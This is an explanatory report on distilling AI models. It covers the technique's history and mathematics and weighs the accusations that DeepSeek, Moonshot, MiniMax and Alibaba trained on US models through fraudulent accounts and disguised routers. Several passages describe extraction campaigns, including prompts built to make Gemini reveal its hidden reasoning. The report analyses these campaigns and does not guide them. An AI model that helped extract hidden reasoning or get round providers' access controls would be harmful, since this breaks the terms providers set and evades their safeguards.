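# Distillation from rival AI models: the accusations, the borrowed compute, and the difference from theft

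## What training on another company's model involves

Distillation means training one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, called the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own models. But since January 2025, US companies, and later US government agencies, have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models at scale, in breach of the terms under which the owners sell access.

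Most of these accusations arise when a developer releases a model that performs close to the best in the world, but the computing power the developer is known to have, or says it used, looks too small for the result. The Chinese company DeepSeek quoted a training cost of $5.6 million for one of its models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, calls that figure misleading because it omits the true cost of data that the agencies say DeepSeek took from US models.

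Other possible explanations are that the developer has better methods, that it has more chips than outsiders know of, or that its model is weaker than its scores suggest. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argues in his Interconnects essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Chinese laboratories approach benchmarks in a way that makes them look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, a US official says that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations call it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Judging between these accounts requires knowing how a developer builds a model and at which points it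 can use another company's model.

### How a developer trains a language model

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that average roughly three quarters of an English word. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around it picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and see every probability.

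Training has two phases. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest run, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, much of it from the public internet. Post-training then shapes particular skills and behaviour, mainly through two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example answers and the model learns to reproduce them token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a problem, and a checker, such as a set of software tests or a second model, gives each attempt a score called the reward. Training then makes the strategies behind the high scores more likely.

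Good example answers help a model during supervised fine-tuning and again during reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that a model with good supervised fine-tuning solves more of the problems it meets in reinforcement learning, so it learns from more advanced attempts.

All of this is arithmetic on chips. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and total FLOP is the usual measure of training compute. Generating text also takes FLOP, and both reinforcement learning and distillation need a lot of machine-written text before any weights change.

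The leading US companies keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models, mainly through an API, which lets customers' software send prompts and receive answers. Providers count suspected distillation in exchanges, each made up of one prompt and its response. Many of these models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and many providers hide it from customers.

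### Two senses of the word

The term "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which describes how to compress a large model, or a group of models, into one cheap enough to serve to many users. Besides its top answer, a trained classifier assigns small probabilities to the wrong answers. Given an image of a BMW, it might assign a very low probability to "garbage truck", but a far lower one to "carrot". A smaller "student" model trained to match all of these probabilities (the "soft targets") learns which things resemble each other.

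The difficulty is that the informative probabilities can be tiny. In their example a handwritten 2 gets a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and numbers that small have almost no effect on training. Hinton and colleagues therefore flattened the distribution. If $z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, its probability is

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

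where $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. At $T = 20$ the thousandfold ratio between the 3 and the 7 shrinks to about 1.4, and both become large enough for the student to learn from. The student trains at the same high temperature and goes back to 1 afterwards.

On a standard set of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft targets. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected one setting that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

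Distillation now has a looser, colloquial meaning, which Lambert gives in *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training as training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, with no requirement to match probabilities. The shift from the stricter sense goes back to Kim and Rush's *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), on machine translation. They wanted the student to match the teacher's distribution over whole sentences, but there are far too many possible sentences to sum over, so they used a single likely output in place of the distribution. They trained a teacher, had it translate the training set, and trained the student on those translations as if they were correct. The last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that a model wrote the examples.

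To illustrate what is lost, suppose the prompt is "She poured the coffee into the" and, for simplicity, only four words can follow.

| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability |
|---|---|---|
| mug | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| cup | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| sink | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| thermos | 0.02 | 0.10 |

In the original sense of distillation, the student minimises $-\sum_k q(k)\log p(k)$, where $q$ is the teacher's column and $p$ its own. Seeing the teacher's column once is enough for it to lower "mug", raise "cup" a good deal and nearly drop "thermos". In today's sense, the student sees only the word the teacher wrote. If that was "mug", the student minimises $-\log p(\text{mug})$, which pushes "mug" up from 0.70, further from the teacher's figure. This error averages out over many samples, since "mug" will turn up about 55 times in a hundred and "cup" about 35. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy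 Distillation*, a post from an AI company that sells model training, notes that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution and arrives at the same objective. But it takes many samples. After a hundred, there is still about a 13% chance that "thermos" has not appeared once. This is one reason the disputes are so much about token counts.

A rival's API generally leaves a developer with the second method, because it returns text and, at best, a few probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide it has since archived, describes an API that let customers see at most five likely alternatives at each position. That would have covered my four-word table, but not the long tail of small probabilities where Hinton and colleagues found much of the useful information. Access seems to have narrowed since. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* describes a layer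 that lets customers use OpenAI's software with Claude, and it lists requests for token probabilities as ignored and the corresponding field as always empty. The evidence for the newest OpenAI and Google models is weaker because it comes from users. One post in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message saying that reasoning models do not support token probabilities, and the Google forum post *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* reports that the feature stopped working after Gemini 2.5 Flash.

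Lambert notes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that matching probabilities token by token also often requires the teacher and student to share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Models from the same company can usually share one, but rivals' models often don't.

### Four uses of a teacher's outputs

CNAS distinguishes four ways in which a developer can use a stronger model, and they enter training at different points.

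The broadest method is synthetic data, in which the developer prompts the teacher for worked problems, code, dialogues or whole scenarios and trains on the results, either in pre-training or in supervised fine-tuning. Reuters found a small, fully documented case in a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

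Chain-of-thought extraction is the same process, except that developers also collect the model's reasoning. They use it in pre-training or supervised fine-tuning. A final answer may be a single number, but the reasoning behind it can run to thousands of tokens, and in supervised fine-tuning the new model learns to imitate each one. This makes the reasoning valuable for training, which is also why providers hide it. According to Lambert's lecture, closed APIs stopped returning reasoning traces, and developers then either tried to trick models into revealing them or turned to open models, whose full reasoning anyone can read. Some providers still offer access to reasoning. In a late-2025 copy of Anthropic's compatibility documentation, the compatibility layer does not return Claude's detailed thinking, but customers who want its step-by-step output are directed to the company's native API.

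A teacher model used for data cleaning may write none of the text that the student trains on. It marks duplicates, errors and junk in text the developer already has before pre-training, or subtle reasoning mistakes in the examples for fine-tuning. Interconnects describes most distillation as this fairly benign kind of work, in which many tokens of model use refine existing data into a few good training tokens. A developer can therefore draw far more tokens from an API than it trains on, so a large token count is hard to interpret without knowing how the tokens were used.

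The fourth use is grading, which CNAS calls reward modelling, and it is part of reinforcement learning. Simple answers such as 1 + 2 = 3 are easy to check, but it takes a very capable judge to tell whether a whole program that a model has translated into another programming language still does everything the original did. A developer without such a judge can send its model's attempts to a rival's model for scoring. The student then learns from its own scored attempts, without imitating the teacher.

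Whether cleaning and grading count as distillation is partly a matter of taste. Interconnects uses a broad definition, under which any synthetic data from a model one doesn't own is arguably distillation. I follow the CNAS list, but a claim that a company "distilled" a rival's model is incomplete without specifying which of the four practices the company used, because they leave different traces and save different amounts of work.

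Learning from a teacher's text also has known weaknesses. Thinking Machines compares it to watching a chess grandmaster, who plays superb moves but in positions a novice will rarely reach. If a student model makes an early mistake that its teacher never makes, it ends up in a situation its training examples didn't cover, and its errors can compound over a long answer. Students can also pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. Interconnects adds that outputs from a particular teacher sometimes make a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict, so turning outputs into a better model is a research problem in itself.

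### An ordinary technique

Distillation is common. According to CNAS, Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, distilled its premium model into smaller ones whose weights it published, and OpenAI sells distillation tools to business customers. Lambert's textbook describes laboratories that train a large model mainly to produce data for the ones they release. He writes that developers of open models commonly distil from closed APIs.

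The Allen Institute for AI is a good example of an open developer because it publishes what it does. For its open model Olmo 3, it had a supervised fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens, according to Interconnects. To generate synthetic data, it used donated cloud credits and millions of GPU hours (one graphics chip running for one hour) on a US government supercomputer. Lambert worked on Olmo 3, so he has a stake in the technique's reputation, but also more direct experience of it than most people who write about it.

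The original, probability-matching form of distillation has come back inside companies. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a community article on the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face, surveys the technical reports of recent models. Google trained Gemma 3 with knowledge distillation from a larger teacher. For its V4 model, DeepSeek trained a separate expert for each domain and then merged them into a single student. NVIDIA used a similar method for Nemotron 3 Ultra, with more than ten specialised teachers. In both merging methods, the student writes its own answers and the teachers score every token, which is called on-policy distillation. This takes little computing. Alibaba's Qwen team reported 74.4% on a mathematics competition benchmark after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation, against 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. Because the method requires the teacher's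 probabilities for whatever the student writes, it is mostly used within one company's family of models.

Companies can distill from their own models, as DeepSeek does in the DeepSeek-V4 recipe, so the word "distillation" in a Chinese company's technical report is not in itself an admission that it trained on a rival's model.

### Where the dispute begins

Distillation is an ordinary technique, but it becomes disputed depending on how the developer got the outputs and what it had agreed to. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's bar training competing systems without permission, as Reuters summarises them. Providers also don't offer their services in certain regions. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged breaches of both its terms and its regional restrictions, and said that the exchanges with its models had run through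 thousands of fraudulent accounts.

I use "unauthorised distillation" to mean distillation that breaks the provider's terms or its limits on access. US sources often prefer "adversarial distillation" or "distillation attack", which can be narrower. CNAS counts circumventing technical, contractual, identity or geographic controls as unauthorised access, which is close to my definition, but it calls the distillation adversarial only when the model is for a foreign adversary or a company under one's jurisdiction. By that wording, a Californian start-up that broke the same contract in the same way would be an unauthorised distiller but not an adversarial one.

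Such start-ups and universities have existed for years. Interconnects reports that the ban on competitive use is old, that US academics and open-model builders worried about it in 2022 and 2023, that the worry faded during 2024, and that no provider acted against the smaller builders. That history may reflect neglect or tolerance of small-scale use. Either way, it helps explain why Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when the US Commerce Department raised the subject in July 2026, while saying they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft. Reuters states that distillation is not illegal. A particular campaign could still break the law, depending on how the developer gained access and what it took.

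Claims of unauthorised access and claims of distillation also rest on different evidence. A provider can see false names, shared payment details, traffic from a closed region and the prompts themselves in its own records, and a hundred thousand requests for graded solutions don't look like ordinary use. But it can't see what happened to the answers afterwards, because the training took place on another company's machines. Proof of a network of false accounts is therefore good evidence of unauthorised access but only indirect evidence of distillation. The Shanghai researchers, by contrast, published exactly what they did with o1's answers, so their paper establishes that they trained on them but not whether OpenAI's terms allowed it.

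### Why a developer short of chips wants it

US export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy. A company may therefore have money it cannot spend on chips, and an API is one of the few other ways to buy computing power. The provider's chips do the work, and the customer pays by the token without having to finance or build a data centre. According to Interconnects, getting access to a forbidden API is far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips and setting them up. A former Alibaba engineer also told Reuters that the attraction is being able to keep the good answers from an expensive query and train on them repeatedly.

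The later estimates depend on distinguishing three quantities. The first, which I will call outsourced generation compute, is the FLOP that the provider's chips use to produce the outputs. In one Thinking Machines experiment, a small student was trained on 400,000 prompts with answers from a teacher about four times its size. The company estimated that the teacher used $8.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP and the student $3.8 \times 10^{20}$. If another company had owned the teacher, about 70% of the computation would have run on that company's chips. That share would be lower with a larger student.

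The second is the teacher's training compute, which the student benefits from but doesn't use up. Accusers usually mean the third, avoided compute, which is the extra FLOP the student's developer would have needed to reach the same capability without the teacher. It can be much larger than the outsourced compute, because a developer with no strong model of its own cannot produce equally good answers just by running a weak one for longer and would have to train a better model first. It can also be close to nothing, as when the teacher only cleaned data that a freely available model could have cleaned nearly as well.

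Reinforcement learning limits how much of the computing a developer can shift to a rival's model. In that stage the student model has to generate its own attempts, which according to Interconnects accounts for most of the cost. Even if a rival's model scores the attempts, a developer that relies heavily on reinforcement learning still needs a large supply of chips.

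## Checking the claim that DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's models

The best-known accusation concerns R1, a model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, credits R1's skill to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a developer can borrow least from a rival. Like OpenAI's o1, which came out in late 2024, R1 reasons step by step before it answers. DeepSeek reported that R1 rivalled or beat leading US models on a range of tests, at a fraction of their cost. On the Monday after the release, technology stocks lost almost $1 trillion in value, and within two days the accusation was public.

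"DeepSeek copied OpenAI" can mean that people tied to DeepSeek collected a lot of text through OpenAI's API, that DeepSeek trained a model on that text, or that R1's reasoning came from o1. Most public accounts don't distinguish between these claims.

### January 2025

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, spoke first, telling Fox News on 28 January that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models. He did not say what the evidence was, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025). He was more tentative about the more serious charge of intellectual property theft, which he called "possible", according to Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025).

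OpenAI was more careful than Sacks in its reply to him. The company said it knew that groups in China were trying to replicate American models, using distillation among other methods. About DeepSeek, it said only that it was reviewing "indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" and would share more as it learned more.

OpenAI went slightly further with the Financial Times. According to Report's *OpenAI says it has evidence China’s DeepSeek used its model* (2025), OpenAI had seen "some evidence" of distillation, which it suspected came from DeepSeek. The article's headline and opening line make the firmer claim that OpenAI had found evidence that DeepSeek used its models to train a competitor. Both versions spread worldwide, but only the weaker one keeps OpenAI's hedge. OpenAI declined to give details of the evidence, according to investingLive's *OpenAI says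 it has evidence China’s DeepSeek used its model* (2025).

The most specific allegation came from anonymous sources, who told Bloomberg that Microsoft's security researchers had seen "individuals they believe may be linked to DeepSeek" exfiltrating a large amount of data through OpenAI's API in the fall of 2024. Microsoft told OpenAI, and the two companies opened an investigation. The sources said the activity could breach OpenAI's terms or mean that the group was getting around limits on how much data it could obtain. Microsoft declined to comment, and DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not immediately respond.

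This is a useful lead, partly because of the date. DeepSeek released its general-purpose model V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, so text collected that autumn could have gone into the later training of either. But the report gives no token count and does not identify the OpenAI model that supplied the answers. It also hedges the link to DeepSeek twice, with "believe" and "may be". "Exfiltrating" is a security term for smuggling data out of a system, whereas any paying customer can get answers through the API. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, so the two companies are not independent sources.

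### The memo of February 2026

OpenAI returned to the subject a year later, in a memo to the House Select Committee on China dated 12 February 2026. Seetharaman and Arámburo, who saw the memo for Reuters, quote its two central sentences. OpenAI says it has observed "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways round its access restrictions and reaching its models through "obfuscated third-party routers". Such a router forwards requests, so the provider sees the router and not the customer behind it. OpenAI adds, "We also know that DeepSeek employees developed code to access U.S. AI models", and says the purpose was to collect outputs for distillation "in programmatic ways".

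This is a much firmer claim than the one of January 2025. It refers to DeepSeek employees rather than individuals who may have links to DeepSeek, and it uses "observed" and "know" where the earlier claim used "reviewing indications". OpenAI also made it in writing to a committee of Congress, where a false statement would have worse consequences for the company than a loose remark to a newspaper.

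Even so, the two sentences cover less than they seem to. Most business customers of an API write code to call it, so only the code's purpose and the disguised route make it suspicious. The second sentence also refers to American models in general, and neither sentence gives the amount of text DeepSeek collected. The disguise is good evidence that the users expected OpenAI to refuse them. The public has only OpenAI's word that DeepSeek then trained on the text. According to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling as part of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on US laboratories, in order to train the next generation of R1.

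As the words "next generation" suggest, the memo is mainly about what DeepSeek was doing after R1 came out, including "new, obfuscated methods" that OpenAI said were designed to evade its defences. If the claims are true, they make it more likely that DeepSeek's staff had done something similar in 2024, but they don't prove it. Bloomberg also mentions the investigation that OpenAI and Microsoft opened in early 2025, but reports no result.

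It is also unclear which kind of distillation OpenAI means. Seetharaman and Arámburo define it as a stronger model evaluating a newer model's answers, the grading use, while Bloomberg defines it as training on another model's output. Both definitions may be right. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, told the same House committee that OpenAI had described "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", in which developers also use its models to filter data and to stand in for human feedback. If his summary is accurate, OpenAI is alleging at least three of the four uses that CNAS distinguishes, and each would leave different prompts in its logs. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, gives the memo's title as "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI".

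The claims tend to become more definite as others repeat them. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, summarised the memo a day later in *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), but the word "stole" is not in the sentences that Reuters quotes. The brief also says that both OpenAI and Microsoft claimed in January 2025 that R1 had trained partly on ChatGPT. Microsoft had declined to comment, and OpenAI had said only that this "may" have happened.

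Mahmood cites the House committee's report of April 2025, which found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create R1, and says that independent reporting corroborates this. The two articles he cites as corroboration are from 29 January 2025. Going by their headlines, one reported that OpenAI was investigating and the other reported what Sacks had said. Both articles report the original accusations, so they can't corroborate them.

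Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, is more cautious about the same record. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, finds "strong evidence" that Chinese companies use distillation to extract capabilities from American models. She says public information does not make clear how much it has helped them, and she thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up.

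### How DeepSeek says it trained R1

DeepSeek described its method in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and then at greater length in a peer-reviewed Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025). The most relevant details are in the Nature paper's supplement.

DeepSeek started with V3-Base, the version of V3 that had only been pre-trained, on 14.8 trillion tokens. It first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base without showing it any worked examples. The training problems included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. In mathematics, a program compared the model's final answer with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

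The model attempts each problem several times, and training compares the attempts with one another. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, the attempt gets an advantage of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the whole group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and 4 are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The only outside information is the reference answer. There is no teacher's text anywhere in the calculation.

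But if all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. A base model that solves a problem one time in a hundred gets at least one success in 16 tries about 15% of the time. One that solves it one time in ten does so about 81% of the time. So the quality of V3-Base matters a great deal, and a base model that had absorbed good solutions from elsewhere would learn faster from the same problems. DeepSeek makes a similar argument about its own data, saying that the mathematics and code in pre-training let the model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

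R1 itself was trained in four stages, which the preprint's contents list gives as a "cold start", reinforcement learning focused on reasoning, a large round of supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on all kinds of task.

The cold-start data gave R1 its first reasoning examples, so it is the obvious place to look for o1's output. According to the DeepSeek-AI team, staff gathered thousands of problems and had R1-Zero attempt each one several times. They discarded wrong or unreadable answers, then had V3 tidy the reasoning and write a clear solution. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model produced more examples modeled on those rewrites, and people checked the results. DeepSeek says it chose this style mainly for the product, because users prefer reasoning that reads like a person's first-person thoughts.

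The third stage used far more text. DeepSeek counts 804,745 examples with an average length of 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. Roughly 600,000 are reasoning problems, which DeepSeek had the second-stage model answer many times, keeping only the correct answers. The other 200,000 or so cover writing, factual questions, translation and some software work, and DeepSeek reused some of them from V3's fine-tuning data.

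By this account, R1 had several teacher models, all of them DeepSeek's own. The paper uses the word "distillation" for the reverse process, in which DeepSeek trained smaller open models on R1's outputs.

Mahmood writes in his testimony that in the original attacks DeepSeek's researchers "likely used a few accounts to create a few thousand data samples", citing DeepSeek's own paper. The Nature supplement does describe thousands of problems at the cold start, but in its account R1-Zero answered them. DeepSeek may be hiding something, but the paper is not evidence of fraudulent accounts.

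### What DeepSeek admits and what it denies

DeepSeek answered the claim most directly during peer review of its R1 paper. R1 was apparently the first major language model to go through that process. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek told the referees R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It also conceded that its base model's training data included AI-written text from the web.

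In the supplement, DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base only on "plain web pages and e-books", with no synthetic data. It concedes that some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model may have learned indirectly. DeepSeek also says it "did not intentionally include" synthetic data from OpenAI during "cooldown", the final phase of pre-training.

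The two denials are fairly precise. One covers pre-training and the other covers reasoning examples. Neither clearly covers the ordinary example answers DeepSeek used for V3's supervised fine-tuning before releasing it. The description of R1's non-reasoning examples traces some of them back to V3's fine-tuning set but no further. That part of R1's training data is small. The "general" category has 177,812 examples averaging 1,420 tokens, about 250 million tokens in all, or 6% of the total. But V3 also cleaned up the cold-start reasoning, judged some of the answers in the third stage, and wrote reasoning for some of the non-reasoning tasks. Anything V3 had learned from OpenAI could have reached R1 that way.

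Other sources are just as hard to trace. To train the models that scored R1 for helpfulness and harmlessness, DeepSeek used ranked responses "generated by models" that it does not name in that passage. DeepSeek also says it obtains proprietary datasets from outside suppliers under signed agreements, according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of an index that grades AI companies on disclosure. A supplier could have used ChatGPT to write its examples without telling DeepSeek, so DeepSeek could honestly deny training on OpenAI's models and still be wrong. There is no public evidence that a supplier did this.

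DeepSeek has an obvious interest in denying the claim, but it volunteered the awkward fact about OpenAI's answers on the web and described its recipe in enough detail for others to try it. Referees can test whether a written account is consistent, but they had no published training set to check it against. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?*, by a researcher in AI governance, objects to DeepSeek's paper on this ground among others and calls for mandatory documentation of training data and independent audits. The Stanford index does not independently confirm DeepSeek's account, because the passage it records about OpenAI's answers is word for word from the supplement.

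DeepSeek has said much less about the accounts. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters about the memo, just as they had not immediately responded to Bloomberg a year earlier. Even if everything DeepSeek has said about its training data is true, someone there could still have collected OpenAI's outputs for tests or for a model that was never released.

### What o1's hidden reasoning rules out

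The main technical objection to the accusation is that DeepSeek could not have copied o1's reasoning because OpenAI did not show o1's chain of thought. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts o1, which hid its steps, with R1, which showed all of them.

The objection is strong against the claim that R1 learned to reason by imitating o1. R1's mathematics examples average about 6,100 tokens, mostly the kind of step-by-step reasoning that o1 kept hidden. DeepSeek also has a detailed alternative explanation in R1-Zero, which learned to reason by trial and error.

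However, a provider can fail to keep reasoning hidden. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI’s Latest Rivals Are Getting Help From… OpenAI* (The Information) that researchers at OpenAI believed "some rival AI developers" were training reasoning models on data from o1, including its chain of thought. Her source was one person who had spoken to the researchers. DeepSeek may have been among those rivals, but no public evidence ties it to this practice. A developer who gets a model to reveal its reasoning cannot easily tell whether the text is the model's real reasoning or an imitation, and would need a great deal of it to replace the 600,000 examples that R1 used.

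A less obvious way to train on o1 doesn't require its hidden chain of thought. The reward in R1-Zero's mathematics training depends only on the final answer, and o1 showed its final answers to everyone. A developer with hard problems but no answer key could have used o1's answers as the key and trained a model to reach them through its own reasoning. This would count as distillation under a broad definition. The gain for DeepSeek would probably have been modest, since it says that its mathematics problems came from exams and competitions, which normally have published answers.

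The objection is weakest against the claim that DeepSeek trained on ordinary answers. OpenAI's earlier models wrote out their working when a user asked for it. They could also have written example answers for V3, cleaned its data or graded its attempts, and DeepSeek would not have needed o1 for any of this. This version of the claim fits the dates best, because Microsoft's researchers reportedly saw the traffic in the autumn and V3 came out in December. Neither of DeepSeek's two denials covers it. These reasons make it the version most worth investigating, though the omission isn't evidence of guilt. If it is true, OpenAI's answers would have reached R1 through V3.

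DeepSeek agrees with its accusers that the web pages used to train V3-Base contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. It says there were a "significant number" but gives no figure. If they made up one token in a thousand, V3-Base would have been trained on about 15 billion tokens of them, more than three times the length of R1's whole supervised set. Some of those pages would have contained step-by-step solutions from models that did not hide their reasoning, the sort of material that helps a base model get its first answers right. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* also raises the possibility that OpenAI's outputs were in the web data, and explains why R1's reinforcement learning needed a strong base model.

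But "attack" is a poor word for collecting these answers from the web, and it is hard to call it unauthorised distillation, because the people who posted the answers held the OpenAI accounts and DeepSeek's crawler collected public pages. Other developers who crawled the web in the same period took in much the same pages, so the pages can't explain why DeepSeek did better than those developers. The pages could explain why V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT, which Mahmood treats as a sign of how much DeepSeek had distilled.

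### The claims one by one

OpenAI keeps records of what its models wrote, including o1's hidden reasoning, and DeepSeek presumably keeps its training data. An auditor trusted by both sides could search the training data for long passages that also appear in OpenAI's records. A match of several hundred tokens would be very unlikely to occur by chance. Finding no match would prove less, because DeepSeek had people and models rewrite some of its examples.

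| Claim | Who makes it | Public evidence | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People linked to DeepSeek took a large amount of data from OpenAI's API in late 2024 | Unnamed sources, to Bloomberg | The sources' account; no volumes, accounts or prompts | OpenAI's and Microsoft's logs, with payment and identity records, open to an outside reviewer |
| DeepSeek employees disguised their access and wrote code to collect outputs | OpenAI, in its 2026 memo | Written statements to Congress, which Seetharaman and Arámburo quote | The code, and records from the routers and resellers |
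| DeepSeek deliberately trained a model on OpenAI's outputs | Sacks; the House committee ("highly likely"); OpenAI | Inference from the alleged access; DeepSeek's denials cover pre-training and reasoning examples | A search of V3's fine-tuning data for text in OpenAI's logs |
| R1 learned its reasoning from o1 | Some accusers imply it; Palazzolo reports a similar belief about unnamed rivals | None specific to DeepSeek, which denies it and has published another recipe | A comparison of the cold-start examples with o1's stored reasoning |
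| V3-Base absorbed OpenAI-written text from the web | The DeepSeek-AI team | DeepSeek's own admission, without a quantity | A count of such text in a sample of the pre-training data |

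## Weighing the accusations of 2026

The public accounts of OpenAI's case against DeepSeek contain no figure for how much text DeepSeek took. From February 2026 other accusers published figures, and by September they had named eight Chinese companies. Nearly all the large figures come from Anthropic, and nobody has independently verified them.

### Google and Anthropic publish counts

Google's accusation came first, on 12 February, the date of OpenAI's memo to Congress about DeepSeek. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group, describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini, Google's main model. Customers normally receive a summary of Gemini's reasoning, and these prompts were meant to make it write out the reasoning in full. They covered many kinds of task, and Google concluded that the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages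 other than English. Google says it recognised the attack as it happened and protected the reasoning, but it doesn't name the sender. It blames private companies and researchers around the world for such attempts, and says it saw no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 from the government-backed hacking groups it tracks.

Eleven days later, Anthropic's more specific *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, which it says targeted agentic coding, in which a model works through a software task in many steps. It attributes over 3.4 million to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, on coding, data analysis, computer vision and the use of tools. It attributes just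 over 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the company at the centre of the 2025 dispute.

Even a small number of outputs can matter if they are valuable. Anthropic says some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, a use that CNAS calls reward modelling. Others asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already finished, or to give politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted the safe replies to train its own models to steer away from those subjects.

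Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, was more confident about the scale of the alleged distillation than about its effect. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, he calls the capability gains "meaningful" and "substantial", though Anthropic could not precisely quantify them.

Anthropic accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities in a letter of 10 June to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee. According to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind on the company.

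### The US government's accusations

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo on distillation. In it he accused "foreign entities, principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns, as quoted in PC Gamer. He also described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander".

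A State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. Anthropic had named the same three companies two months earlier, so the cable may only be repeating Anthropic's findings.

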